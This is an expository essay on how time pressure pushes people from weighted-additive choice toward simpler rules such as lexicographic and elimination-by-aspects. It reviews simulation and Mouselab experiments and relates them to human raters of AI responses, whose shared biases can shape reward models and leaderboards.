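# Time Pressure and the Shift to Simpler Decision Rules, in Laboratory Choices and in Ratings of AI Responses

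## Choosing between options with several attributes when time is short

Multi-attribute choice means choosing between options that each have values on several attributes, such as price and quality. A standard example is renting a flat, where one may be cheap but far from work and another close to work but dark. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied such choices since at least the 1950s, and much of their work concerns the rules people use to choose based on these values. Time pressure is a deadline, or a penalty for every second used, that leaves people less time than they would otherwise take. People under time pressure read faster and read less, but it is harder to establish whether they also switch to a simpler rule, and how often.

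The question also applies to raters, the people who compare or score AI responses for companies that build AI chat systems. Their choices help shape the next model. AI responses also vary in several attributes, including accuracy, how fully they follow the user's instructions, clarity, and formatting. A rater with an hour for one pair of responses can check all of these, but a rater with two minutes probably has to leave something out.

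### The rules, on one pair of responses

Suppose a rater compares two AI responses, A and B, and could score each from 0 to 10 on four attributes if she took the time. Each attribute has a weight, invented for this example, that reflects how much it should count.

| Attribute | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .45 | 8 | 4 |
| Following instructions | .30 | 5 | 7 |
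| Clarity | .15 | 6 | 7 |
| Formatting | .10 | 3 | 9 |

Under the weighted additive rule, the rater multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and chooses the option with the higher total. A gets 3.60 + 1.50 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 6.30, and B gets 1.80 + 2.10 + 1.05 + 0.90 = 5.85. A wins narrowly, and the comparison takes eight multiplications, six additions and a final check of which total is higher. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, note that decision researchers often recommend this procedure, and they use it as the standard for judging simpler rules.

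With the equal-weight rule, the rater skips the multiplications and adds up the raw scores, which gives 22 for A and 27 for B, so B wins. This rule has had serious defenders, and if the four weights were nearly equal, it would rarely favor a different option than the weighted totals. But here accuracy carries almost half the weight, and it is the only attribute on which A scores higher.

Tallying is cruder still, because it also ignores the size of each difference. The rater counts the attributes on which each response is better. A is better on one and B on three, so the rater chooses B. Payne and colleagues call this the majority of confirming dimensions. With more than two options, the winner of the first pair is compared with the next option, and so on until one is left.

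A rater who uses a lexicographic rule compares the responses on the most important attribute, picks the better one, and goes to the next attribute only if they tie. If accuracy matters most, and A scores 8 on it and B scores 4, A wins after one comparison. In a softer version, the lexicographic semi-order, a difference too small to notice also counts as a tie. Something similar can happen when a rater doesn't have time to tell which response is more accurate. She treats them as tied even if one is more accurate, and moves on to the next attribute, following instructions, where B wins 7 to 5.

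Take-the-best is the best-known relative of the lexicographic rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, designed it for questions that have a right answer, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If a person has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one. If she has heard of both, she recalls cues one at a time and never adds them together. She starts with the cue she trusts most, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league. If she knows that one city has a team but doesn't know that the other does, she picks the city with the team. Otherwise she tries the next cue, and if no cue separates the cities she guesses.

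Take-the-best ranks cues by validity, which is roughly how reliably each one points to the right answer, while a lexicographic rule ranks attributes by how much the chooser cares about them. The two rankings are easy to confuse when people rate AI responses. A rater may put formatting first because she likes tidy formatting for its own sake, or because she takes it as a sign that the content is sound.

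In elimination by aspects, as Payne and colleagues used it, the chooser starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that scores below a cutoff, and moves on to the next most important attribute until one option is left. With a cutoff of 5, the chooser drops B on accuracy and picks A. With a cutoff of 4, both responses pass on accuracy, instructions and clarity, but A scores 3 for formatting, so the chooser drops it and picks B.

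Amos Tversky's original model also involved chance. According to *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), the chooser picks an attribute at each stage with a probability proportional to its importance. With a cutoff of 5, only accuracy can remove B and only formatting can remove A, so the outcome depends on which comes up first. Accuracy comes up first with probability .45 / (.45 + .10), or about .82. The same rater with the same weights would therefore choose B about 18 times in 100, even if she applied her rule correctly.

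Herbert Simon's satisficing rule also uses cutoffs, but the chooser reads one option at a time and takes the first that clears every cutoff. With cutoffs of 4, A fails on formatting and B passes. With cutoffs of 3, both would pass, and the rater would choose whichever response they read first.

Researchers divide these rules into compensatory and non-compensatory ones. Under a compensatory rule, a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another. If B's score for following instructions rose from 7 to 9, its weighted total would rise to 6.45, enough to beat A despite B's weak accuracy. The weighted additive, equal-weight and tallying rules are all compensatory. The lexicographic rule, elimination by aspects and satisficing are non-compensatory. For example, B could score 10 on everything except accuracy and a rater using the lexicographic rule would still choose A. A compensatory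 rule can still be very rough, as tallying is.

The rules also go with different reading orders. Someone computing a weighted sum would naturally read all of one option before moving to the next (option-wise search), while someone deciding lexicographically first compares all options on one attribute (attribute-wise search). Experimenters can record reading order, and much of the later research uses it to try to tell one rule from another.

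If the lexicographic rule ranks formatting first instead of accuracy, it chooses B, by 9 to 3. The effort is the same, two values and one comparison, but the choice is different. With accuracy first, this rule, the simplest one, chose the same response as the full weighted sum, while the equal-weight rule, which requires the rater to read all eight values, chose the other. So a simple rule need not be a surface rule, meaning one that relies on features visible without checking the content, such as length, formatting and a confident tone. A single invented pair can't show how often simple rules agree with the weighted sum, but Payne and colleagues studied that question with a simulation.

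The usual explanation is that people choose a decision rule by weighing the effort it takes against its chance of picking the best option. A deadline favors simpler rules, because a weighted sum is worth little if nobody has time to finish it. Hults (1989), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Category Accessibility on Decision Making Processes*, recounts an experiment by Christensen-Szalanski (1980) that fits this explanation. People who faced an immediate deadline used less complex methods, were more likely to say they would have preferred a different, more complex method if they had had the time, and were less confident in their final decisions. They seem to have known that they were compromising, which is some evidence that they used a simpler method because of the deadline and that their idea of a good method had stayed the same.

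### Reading faster, reading less, deciding differently

Research on deadlines borrows three responses from J. G. Miller's 1960 work on how people cope with more information than they can handle. Acceleration means processing the same information faster. Filtration means processing only part of it, classically the most important part. Avoidance means giving up on the problem, at the extreme by choosing at random. Payne and colleagues treat avoidance as the most extreme form of a broader response, changing the decision rule. Milder forms include switching from a weighted sum to elimination by aspects.

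In the pair above, a rater who only speeds up still reads and weights all eight values, and she picks A if she makes no slips. One slip could be enough to change her choice. If she skims B and scores its accuracy as 6 when it deserves a 4, B's total becomes 6.75 and B wins, although her rule is the same. A rater who filters in the classic way considers only accuracy and instructions, and she picks A because the shortened sums are 5.10 for A and 3.90 for B. If she instead drops accuracy because checking facts takes longest, the sums become 2.70 for A and 4.05 for B, and she picks B even though she is still weighting and adding. A rater who tallies, or who looks only at formatting, picks B because she has changed her rule.

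All of this matters for reading the experiments, since a hurried person who chooses B could have got there by any of these routes.

Most later work starts from Peter Wright's 1974 experiment. Wright regarded time pressure as one more way of making a task complex and argued that people would respond by simplifying. According to Hults, students chose a car under different time limits, and Wright looked for the mathematical model that best predicted their choices. Under time limits, the best model had a negative bias, meaning that bad values counted for more than good ones. The interpretation was that hurried people try to limit possible losses and pay less attention to possible gains.

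Wright and Weitz followed in 1977 with a study of women evaluating birth control devices. They varied the time available, whether the women expected to use the product immediately or in six months, and whether they had to choose or could keep searching. Hurried women ignored fine distinctions between undesirable outcomes. If they also expected to use the product immediately, they became more sensitive to moderate risks of pregnancy and side effects. The women based their decisions on several factors together only when they had ample time and expected immediate use. Of the findings in the two studies, this is the closest to a change of rule.

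Any shift in strategy is still inferred from choices. A model with a negative bias can fit because people attended only to the bad values, because they read everything and weighted the bad values more heavily, or because they had moved to a rule with cutoffs. Payne and colleagues credit Wright with the point that correlating the information people received with their choices cannot, on its own, demonstrate a shift in strategy. Zakay and Wooler (1984) found that people under time pressure chose the option with the highest additive value less often. These people may have changed their rule, or they may have still been adding but made mistakes because they were hurrying.

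In *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981) recorded what people looked at while choosing between gambles. Thirty-six people chose between two gambles at a time and had 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each choice. Each gamble had an amount to win, an amount to lose, and a probability for each. The two gambles in a pair had the same expected value, meaning the same average payoff over many plays, but differed in their stakes and in how widely their outcomes spread. People could view one piece of information at a time, in any order.

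With 8 seconds to choose between gambles, people tended to spend more of their time on the amount they could lose and the probability of losing it. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at the amount they could win and the probability of winning it. They also took fewer risks under the tightest limit, choosing gambles with a smaller spread or smaller stakes, and what a person looked at was related to what she chose. Payne and colleagues add that people under time pressure in this study also spent less time on each item. Ben Zur and Breznitz regarded this combination of filtration (focusing on some of the information) and acceleration (processing it faster) as close to the best a person can do with too much information and a deadline.

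Because both gambles in a pair had the same expected value, the shift towards safety cannot have come from less careful calculation of which one paid more on average, so time pressure must have changed what people attended to. However, attending to losses first is compatible with several decision rules, and a study of thirty-six people under three time limits could not distinguish them. In 1986, Payne and colleagues knew of no studies that had tracked people's search for information and shown that time pressure makes them change their rule. They ran two experiments to look for such evidence.

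Testing the idea that people filter by importance also requires a measure of importance that does not depend on what they look at when hurried. Wright, and Ben Zur and Breznitz, found that people in a hurry concentrate on negative information, while Svenson, Edland and Slovic found in 1990 that they concentrate on positive information. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, reconcile the findings by proposing that people always kept the more important information, which was negative in some of these tasks and positive in others. That may well be right, but no result could contradict it if importance is inferred only from the hurried behaviour. Experimenters could instead set weights in advance, as with the invented weights for A and B, or ask people to state their own while they have plenty of time. Looking for bad marks also does not necessarily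 lead people to the important ones. A rater who compared only the lowest score of each response would choose B, whose lowest is 4, over A, whose lowest is 3.

Maule and Summers distinguish large changes, where people replace their decision rule, from smaller ones such as filtering and acceleration. They focus on the smaller changes and report that no research had worked out how the two levels relate. Earlier laboratory work had found that some people let the deadline pass, and that others fall back on habit and choose as they have chosen before. In one experiment, a small group accounted for all the late responses. Maule and colleagues had also found that filtering and acceleration were negatively correlated, which suggests that people lean towards one or the other. When Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced managers and other professionals about a recent decision under time pressure, the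 replies fell into six ways of adapting. Self-reports are weak evidence of what people did, but the range suggests that people may not all react to a deadline in the same way. Habit could matter particularly for raters, who may compare hundreds of pairs of responses. A rater who has found that the longer response is usually better may choose the longer one in the next pair out of habit.

### Where raters' comparisons go

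A rater usually sees a prompt and two responses and marks the one she prefers. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that learns to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. They then train the chat model to produce responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs. Public leaderboards also use comparisons. On the site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read responses from two unnamed models and vote, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. Both uses commonly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response (or each AI model, on a leaderboard) has a strength, and one with strength a beats one with strength b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). If two models are equally good but voters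 prefer the one with neater formatting 55 times in 100, the formula gives it a lead of ln(.55/.45), about 0.2, or some 35 points on the chess rating scale. The data contain the winner of each comparison but usually not the rule the rater used, so a vote from a rater who weighed everything counts the same as one from a rater who glanced at the headings.

Random errors by hurried raters are therefore less of a concern than a bias they share. Random errors add noise to the scores, but collecting more votes reduces that noise. If many raters ignore the same attribute when short of time, more votes make the score more precise without correcting the bias.

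### Which attribute survives the hurry

The classic claim is that people under time pressure rely on the most important attribute and ignore the rest, while the worry about raters of AI responses is that they rely on the most visible one. Laboratory tasks can hardly distinguish these two tendencies, because the experimenter presents each value as a number or a short phrase, and the chance of losing takes about as long to read as the chance of winning. A hurried person can therefore go straight to the attribute that matters most to her.

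Text is different because some of its attributes take longer to judge than others. A rater can see length and formatting at a glance, and can notice a confident tone almost as quickly. To learn that A deserves an 8 for accuracy and B a 4, she has to read both responses and perhaps look several things up. If she has too little time for that, accuracy may be the first attribute she ignores, even if it matters most to her. She could sincerely rank accuracy first in importance while choosing by something else.

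Both accounts describe filtration, and both fit a lexicographic rule. They differ over which attribute comes first. In the pair above, A wins if that attribute is accuracy, and B wins if it is formatting.

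## What simulations say about which rules survive a deadline

In 1986, Payne and colleagues had a computer apply each rule to thousands of random choice problems and record how much work the rule took and how often it picked the same option as the full weighted sum.

The simulations were meant to put numbers on the effort-accuracy account, the idea that people weigh a rule's effort against its chance of picking the best option. The balance depends on the problem, so the same person might weigh everything when renting a flat but take the cheapest toothpaste. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) later set out the account at book length in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*. The account needs a measure of effort that doesn't come from people's choices, because otherwise anyone could explain any choice of rule after the fact by saying the other rules took too much effort.

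### Counting the steps

Payne and colleagues measure effort by counting elementary information processes, small mental steps that can be combined to carry out any of the rules. The eight processes are reading a value, comparing two options on an attribute, calculating the size of a difference, adding, multiplying a value by its weight, eliminating an option, moving to the next item on the display, and announcing the choice.

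The table below applies a simplified version of this count to responses A and B. This version is an illustration and was not part of the 1986 simulation. It counts every step as 1, leaves out the steps of moving and announcing, and assumes that the rater already knows her weights and cutoffs.

| Rule | Steps for two responses and four attributes | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 8 reads, 8 products, 6 sums, 1 comparison | 23 | A |
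| Equal-weight | 8 reads, 6 sums, 1 comparison | 15 | B |
| Elimination by aspects, cutoff 4 | 8 reads, 8 comparisons, 1 elimination | 17 | B |
| Elimination by aspects, cutoff 5 | 2 reads, 2 comparisons, 1 elimination | 5 | A |
| Lexicographic, accuracy first | 2 reads, 1 comparison | 3 | A |

Elimination by aspects saves effort only if it eliminates an option early. With a cutoff of 4, both responses remain until the rater checks formatting, and by then she has done more work than if she had added up the raw scores.

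The lexicographic rule takes so few steps partly because the rater already knows that accuracy matters most. If she had to read and compare four weights to find that out, the rule would take 10 steps. The weighted sum would rise to 31 steps if she looked up a weight every time she used it, which is how *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) counts them. With both changes, the weighted sum would take about three times as many steps as the lexicographic rule, down from almost eight times.

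The 1986 simulation also counts steps, and the gap between the rules on small problems is even smaller there. For two options with two attributes, weighted adding took 28 steps on average and the lexicographic rule about 21. For eight options with eight attributes, weighted adding took 400 and the lexicographic rule about 173, so the simpler rule saved more work on the larger problem.

### Ten rules on a step budget

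Payne and colleagues programmed ten rules. Eight were the weighted additive rule, the equal-weight rule, tallying, the lexicographic rule, its softer semi-order version, elimination by aspects, satisficing, and choosing at random. The other two were hybrids that used elimination by aspects until three or fewer options remained, then switched to either the weighted additive rule or tallying.

Each problem had 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes, with random values between 0 and 1,000. In half of the conditions the attributes had similar weights, and in the other half a few attributes had most of the weight. Some sets could include dominated options, which are worse than another option on at least one attribute and better on none, while other sets had none. To imitate a deadline, the computer stopped the rule after 50, 100 or 150 steps, and in a fourth condition it let the rule run to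 the end. With two settings for the cutoffs, this made 288 conditions, and the computer ran each rule on 200 problems in each condition.

The results depend heavily on how the computer chose when the budget ran out. Under weighted adding, equal weighting and tallying, it took the best option found so far. Under the lexicographic rule, elimination by aspects and satisficing, it picked at random among the options not yet eliminated.

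The score for each rule was its relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

Value here means the weighted total, so choosing at random scores 0 and weighted adding with unlimited steps scores 1 by definition. In the example, a random pick is worth 6.075 on average, so choosing A scores 1 and choosing B scores −1. These are the only possible scores with two options, so an average of .60 over many pairs would mean the right choice 80 times in 100. With five or eight options, a decent second-best option scores between 0 and 1, so the average score no longer converts to a percentage of right choices.

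The table gives scores for six of the ten rules from the 1986 technical report, which preceded the 1988 journal article. Each cell gives the score with unlimited steps first, then the score with 50 steps.

| Rule | Average steps, no limit | Similar weights, dominated options possible | Uneven weights, dominated options possible | Similar weights, no dominated options | Uneven weights, no dominated options |
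|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 → .28 | 1.00 → .28 | 1.00 → .12 | 1.00 → .24 |
| Equal-weight | 85 | .89 → .72 | .67 → .55 | .41 → .26 | .27 → .18 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | .69 → .47 | .90 → .59 | .67 → .48 | .90 → .60 |
| Elimination by aspects | 82–88 | .67 → .49 | .66 → .65 | .54 → .48 | .56 → .61 |
| Elimination, then weighted adding | 102–106 | .84 → .43 | .79 → .48 | .69 → .27 | .66 → .43 |
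| Tallying | 140–148 | .62 → .23 | .48 → .17 | .07 → −.02 | .09 → .02 |

Some shortcuts do well even without a deadline. When the weights are uneven, the lexicographic rule gets 90% of the available gain for less than 40% of the steps. When the weights are similar and dominated options are possible, equal weighting gets 89% for about half the steps. No shortcut does well in every setting, so a person who wanted good choices for little effort would have to switch rules as the setting changed.

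Tallying did badly throughout. It takes almost as many steps as weighted adding, and when no option dominates another, it is hardly better than chance. With two attributes, for example, each option in a pair must then win on exactly one, so every comparison ends in a tie. The program broke ties in favor of the option that won on the last attribute.

Dominated options generally make simpler rules look better, because comparing almost any of the values is enough to reject an option that is worse on every attribute. Without dominated options, an option that is better than another on one attribute must be worse on some other attribute, so the choice depends on how much each attribute matters. A later simulation paper, *Correlation, Conflict and Choice* (1993), accordingly predicted that people process more of the information and make more trade-offs when attributes are more negatively correlated.

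### Why breadth beats depth

With a limit of 50 steps, weighted adding went from the best rule to one of the worst. The rule takes 400 steps to evaluate eight options with eight attributes, or about 50 per option. A chooser who stops after 50 steps has evaluated one option in full and knows nothing about the other seven, so choosing that option is no better than picking at random.

Someone who uses elimination by aspects or a lexicographic rule first compares all the options on the most important attribute, so when time runs out, she has some idea which options are bad. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure it is better to evaluate every option roughly than to evaluate only some thoroughly. The hybrid rule's results also fit this explanation. With two options, it has none to eliminate and so amounts to weighted adding from the start, and under the tightest time budget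 it did worse than elimination by aspects alone.

Equal weighting is the exception. It goes through the options one at a time, as weighted adding does, yet it scored .72, the best of any rule, when weights were similar and dominated options were possible. Skipping the weights saves about half the steps and reduces accuracy only slightly when the weights are nearly equal.

Payne and colleagues describe elimination by aspects as the most accurate rule in the other three environments, but its lead over the lexicographic rule was .06 in one, .01 in another and zero in the third, with a margin of error of about .03, so it is safer to say that the two rules did about equally well. In one environment, elimination by aspects scored slightly higher with 50 steps than with no limit, which looks like a mistake but may not be. In the example, a rater with a cutoff of 4 drops A, the better response, but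 if she had run out of time after checking accuracy and guessed, she would have picked A half the time.

There was much less reason to switch rules under milder deadlines. With 150 steps, weighted adding still scored .90 to .92, as high as or higher than every other rule. With 100 steps, it scored .77 to .82. The lexicographic rule did clearly better when weights were uneven, scoring .90, but worse when they were similar.

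These scores also average over sets of two, five and eight options, whereas raters usually compare two. Weighted adding needs only 28 steps for two options with two attributes, so a person can finish it even under the severe budget. The totals that Payne and colleagues give work out at roughly six steps per value, or just over 50 for the example pair, which has eight values. A rater comparing two responses on a handful of attributes might therefore finish, or almost finish, a full weighted sum under the harshest limit in the simulation. Much of the collapse of weighted adding comes from larger sets. A rater who spent her whole two minutes on response A and never got to B would have the same problem, but she could avoid it by dividing her time, without changing her rule.

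The simulated values were also so finely graded that two options almost never tied on the most important attribute, so the lexicographic rule nearly always stopped there. A rater who starts with accuracy and can't tell which response is more accurate would have to go on to the next attribute.

### What a step costs

The simulation treats each step as taking the same time, which Payne and colleagues call an oversimplification. Two years later, Bettman and colleagues estimated how long the steps take. They trained seven people to use six of the rules and gave them 20 problems for each rule. The problems described job candidates with scores from 2 to 7 on attributes such as leadership and creativity. Each value was hidden in a box that opened when the person pointed at it with a mouse, but only if it was the correct next box for the rule. Since the researchers knew which steps each problem required,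 they could estimate the time per step from how long people took.

Reading a value took about 1.2 seconds, adding about 0.8 and multiplying about 2.2. The estimates for comparing and eliminating are unreliable, because problems with many comparisons usually also had many eliminations. A model with a separate time for each type of step explained 84% of the variation in response times, while a model with equal times explained 75%, no better than counting how many values people read. Letting the times differ between rules didn't improve the fit, which supports the idea that people build all the rules from the same steps.

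With these times, weighted adding takes about 32 seconds in the example and the lexicographic rule about 2.5, a ratio of 13 to one. Counting every step as equal effort therefore understates what a rater saves when she already knows her most important attribute. But the people in the experiment had to find that attribute on the screen. With two candidates and four attributes, they averaged 33.0 seconds for weighted adding, 17.7 for the lexicographic rule and 15.8 for equal weighting. With six candidates and four attributes, the lexicographic rule was faster than equal weighting, at 46.7 seconds against 71.7, and weighted adding took 154.5. For a choice between two options, then, effort alone gives a hurried person no strong reason to prefer a lexicographic rule to adding up the raw values.

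The simulation also assumes that people apply each rule without error. In this experiment, about 12% of trials contained an error, even though the participants had practised and the software blocked wrong moves. Elimination by aspects, among the most robust rules in the simulation, accounted for 32% of the errors, compared with 27% for weighted adding. Real people would probably do worse with elimination by aspects than the simulation predicts.

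Time and effort also differ. Response times and people's own ratings of effort correlated at only .29. A deadline limits time, but a tired person with no deadline may still avoid a rule because it feels like hard work. There was also a hint, in a sample of only seven, that people choose rules by how hard they personally find the steps. When participants could decide however they liked, the three who were relatively slow at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly, which is what simpler rules would produce. Results in Pachur (2022) similarly suggest that when people choose from information in front of them, the mental effort can favor a non-compensatory rule.

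These effort estimates are for digits on a screen. Reading effort varies in a text, so a rule that starts with accuracy may no longer be easy to apply.

### How anyone could know which rule to use

The simulation shows which rule a person should use for each kind of problem, but she would need to know this without running a simulation in her head. Working out the effort and accuracy of each rule before every choice would usually take longer than using the most accurate rule straight away. She would also have to decide how to choose a rule, then how to make that decision, and so on. This is the most serious objection to the effort-accuracy account, and it led some researchers to abandon the idea that people weigh effort against accuracy at all.

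Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, reply that people learn the answer from experience. On their model, a person notices a few simple features of a problem, such as how many options it has and how uneven the probabilities are. From earlier problems with similar features, she predicts how good a choice each rule will lead to and how long it will take. The value of a rule is then

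expected payoff − (value of a unit of time × expected time)

and she usually uses the rule with the highest value. Now and then she tries a rule she is unsure about, and she updates her predictions when she sees the result. If time becomes more valuable, slow rules lose value first.

Lieder and Griffiths gave the model the ten rules of Payne and colleagues, trained it on ten problems of each of 144 types, and then tested it on problems like those Payne and colleagues had given to people. Time pressure raised its use of the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects by about 30%, and uneven probabilities raised it by about 44%. People's behavior had shifted in the same direction in both cases. An older model, which links rules to types of problem through their past successes, settled on a single rule and never switched. The simulation shows that learning could produce the shift in people,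 but not that it did, because the training problems included deadlines and Lieder and Griffiths could only assume that people arrive at a laboratory with comparable experience.

Their sorting experiment is better evidence because the choice of method was visible. A hundred people learned two ways to put a list of numbers in order. The first is quick for lists that are short or already nearly sorted, and the second is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. They then chose a method for each of several new lists, some twice as long as any they had practised on, knowing that they would have to sort one of them. Of these participants, 83% chose the second method more often when it was the better one than when it was not, compared with about 70% of the model's simulated participants. Models that learn only which method works best on average failed to reproduce this pattern.

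In a second experiment, closer to the choices discussed here, 100 people each made 100 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan, with feedback after each decision. Take-the-best gave the right answer and weighted adding the wrong one in half the problems, and the reverse was true in the other half, so anyone who stuck to one of the two rules would be right half the time. People chose correctly 76% of the time, rising from 70% in the first ten decisions to 80% in the last ten. But 73% of them were right on the first decision, before any feedback. Lieder and Griffiths concede that people may have used some single rule that works on both kinds of problem.

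Rieskamp and Otto showed in 2006 that people gradually move towards take-the-best when it suits their problems and away from it when it doesn't. A simpler model that learns only which rule has worked best on average fitted those data with less than half the squared error of Lieder and Griffiths's model. Each group in the study faced only one kind of problem, so participants had nothing to gain from noticing a problem's features. When problems are that uniform, habit may be enough to explain which rule people use.

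The effort of choosing a rule is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, but it still applies. Predicting from a few features takes little computation, and Lieder and Griffiths estimate that the brain might do it in a fraction of a second. They based that estimate on how fast neurons work, not on timings of people. Their formula counts the effort of carrying out a rule but not of choosing one. When they modelled take-the-best, they also assumed that people look up how reliable every attribute is before settling on a rule, which they acknowledge reduces the effort take-the-best saves. On the example pair, reading four weights first would take more steps than the entire lexicographic rule.

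Learning also depends on the feedback a person gets. In another of Lieder and Griffiths's experiments, looking up values was rarely worth the time, and after practice with feedback the share of problems where people checked any value fell from 37% to 19%. Their points per decision did not fall, so they were right to check less. A rater who never finds out whether she picked the more accurate response still notices how long each comparison takes. If Lieder and Griffiths are right about how people learn, she could come to prefer a fast rule because it is fast, even if it leads her to pick worse responses.

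## Experiments that track what hurried people look at

In the simulation, the rules that held up best under the tightest budget mostly began by comparing all the options on the most important attribute. To find out whether hurried people do the same, Payne and colleagues used a computer program called Mouselab to record which values people looked at, for how long and in what order.

### What Mouselab records

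As in the timing experiment with trained people, each value is hidden in a box that opens only while the cursor is on it. People can therefore read only one value at a time, and Mouselab records which boxes they open, in what order, and for how long.

In both experiments, students chose among four gambles. The gambles had the same four outcomes with the same probabilities, but they paid different amounts, from 1 cent to $9.99. The top row of boxes showed the four probabilities, and each of the next four rows showed one gamble's payoffs, for 20 boxes in all. Each probability serves as an attribute weight, and a gamble's expected value is its weighted total. The most likely outcome is therefore the most important attribute by design, so the researchers didn't have to infer importance from what hurried people looked at.

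Payne and colleagues calculated eight measures for each decision. The number of boxes opened, the total time spent in them and the average time per box show how much people read and how fast. The share of time spent on the most likely outcome shows whether they filter by importance, and a related measure gives the share spent on probabilities rather than payoffs. Two others describe how unevenly a person divides her time among the gambles and among the outcomes. The last is the search-pattern index, which summarizes reading order:

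search-pattern index = (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

An option-wise move goes to another attribute of the same option, and an attribute-wise move goes to the same attribute of another option. The index doesn't count reopening a box or moving diagonally. It runs from +1, when every counted move is option-wise, to −1, when all are attribute-wise.

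Suppose the rater from the earlier example could see the scores of responses A and B only by opening such boxes. If she opened all four of A's boxes and then all four of B's, the index would be +1. If she compared A with B on accuracy, then went back to A to start on instructions, and so on, it would be −1. But if she went from B's accuracy straight to B's instructions, then across to A's, and continued that way, the index would be −.14. She would make the same four comparisons, but three of her seven moves would count as option-wise. Small differences in the index can therefore come from the path a person takes with the mouse.

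The index is also weak evidence of which rule a person used, because different rules can produce the same reading order. Weighted adding and equal weighting both produce option-wise reading. Tallying and lexicographic rules both produce attribute-wise reading, although tallying is compensatory. A more negative index may mean that someone has moved to a rule like elimination by aspects, but that conclusion needs support from the other measures.

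### Fifteen seconds and twenty-five seconds

In the first experiment, 16 Duke University students each made 40 choices, seeing 20 sets of gambles once with no time limit and once with a 15-second limit, in random order. The limit was severe, since pilot participants had taken about 50 seconds without one. A clock in the corner of the screen gradually disappeared, and after 15 seconds a beep sounded and the boxes stopped opening. In half of the sets the four probabilities were similar, and in the other half they were uneven. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each student's choices at random and played it for real money.

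The second experiment used the same procedure with ten students and a limit of 25 seconds.

| Measure | 16 students: no limit → 15 seconds | 10 students: no limit → 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Total time in boxes (seconds) | 25.7 → 8.1 | 26.2 → 12.8 |
| Time per box (seconds) | .67 → .49 | .65 → .56 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | .37 → .40 | .31 → .33 |
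| Search-pattern index | −.22 → −.28 | about 0 → about 0 |

The students with 15 seconds opened boxes faster, but they also had to open fewer, because opening 35 boxes at .49 seconds each takes about 17 seconds. They averaged 16.7 openings for 20 boxes, so they usually can't have completed a full weighted sum, even if they never opened a box twice. Students with 25 seconds averaged 23.2 openings, which could have been enough for one.

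The evidence for filtration is statistically solid at 15 seconds, but the effect is modest. The students spent .37 of their time on the most likely outcome when unhurried and .40 under the 15-second deadline. An even split would have put .25 on each outcome. At 25 seconds, the rise from .31 to .33 fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = .067).

The evidence for a change of rule is weaker. At 15 seconds, the index moved by only .06 towards attribute-wise reading, and chance would produce a shift at least that large about 6 times in 100 (p ≈ .059). Even this may overstate the evidence, because the test relied on 640 decisions made by only 16 people. Uneven probabilities moved the index about four times as far, from −.12 to −.37. The students could evidently reorganize their reading when they had reason to, but the deadline did little to change it.

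Another of the eight measures gives somewhat better support. Under the 15-second limit, the students divided their time among the outcomes less evenly (p < .05), as someone using a lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects would. But filtration, in which a person keeps adding but leaves out the unlikely outcomes, would produce the same result.

Payne and colleagues also checked whether students who read attribute by attribute chose better when the simulation predicted they would. Under the 15-second limit with uneven probabilities, more attribute-wise reading went with better choices in the second half of the session, while in the other conditions more option-wise reading did. This reversal matches the simulation, but the correlation was only −.20 and not significant (p = .08).

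At 25 seconds, the students showed no sign of changing their rule. The index did not change, and option-wise reading was associated with better choices throughout. The same ten students did change their reading order when the probabilities were uneven, so the method could detect such a change.

These results are the source of the often-cited idea that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter, and change their rule only when the first two are not enough. This order is plausible, but Payne and colleagues inferred it by comparing these two small studies and put it forward as a hypothesis. Neither experiment gradually tightened the deadline, so nobody was observed going through the stages. At 15 seconds, all the responses appeared together. The two groups also differed without a time limit, when the index averaged −.22 for the 16 students and about 0 for the other ten. That gap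 is more than three times the size of the shift that the 15-second deadline produced. With groups this small, the different results at 15 and 25 seconds could partly reflect who happened to take part.

### Practice under a deadline

The students also got much better at choosing in a hurry. Payne and colleagues again scored choices by relative accuracy, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for the highest expected value. Under the 15-second limit, the average rose from .33 in the first 20 problems to .63 in the last 20. Without a limit it hardly changed, from .63 to .61, so by the last 20 problems the students chose about as accurately with the deadline as without it. The ten students with a 25-second limit improved similarly, from about .32 to .58.

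The students improved even though they got no feedback on their choices until the end, when they played their only gamble. Lieder and Griffiths's account, in which people learn which rule to use from the payoffs of earlier choices, doesn't easily explain this. The students may have worked out for themselves which boxes were worth opening.

However, the students chose far better in the second half of the session while reading almost the same amount in almost the same order. Between the two halves, the number of boxes opened under the 15-second limit went from about 17.0 to 16.5, and the search-pattern index from about −.27 to −.29. They may have made better use of the values they read, or just got used to the clock and the mouse. Either way, an experiment that records only a person's first few hurried choices would probably exaggerate the harm done by a deadline.

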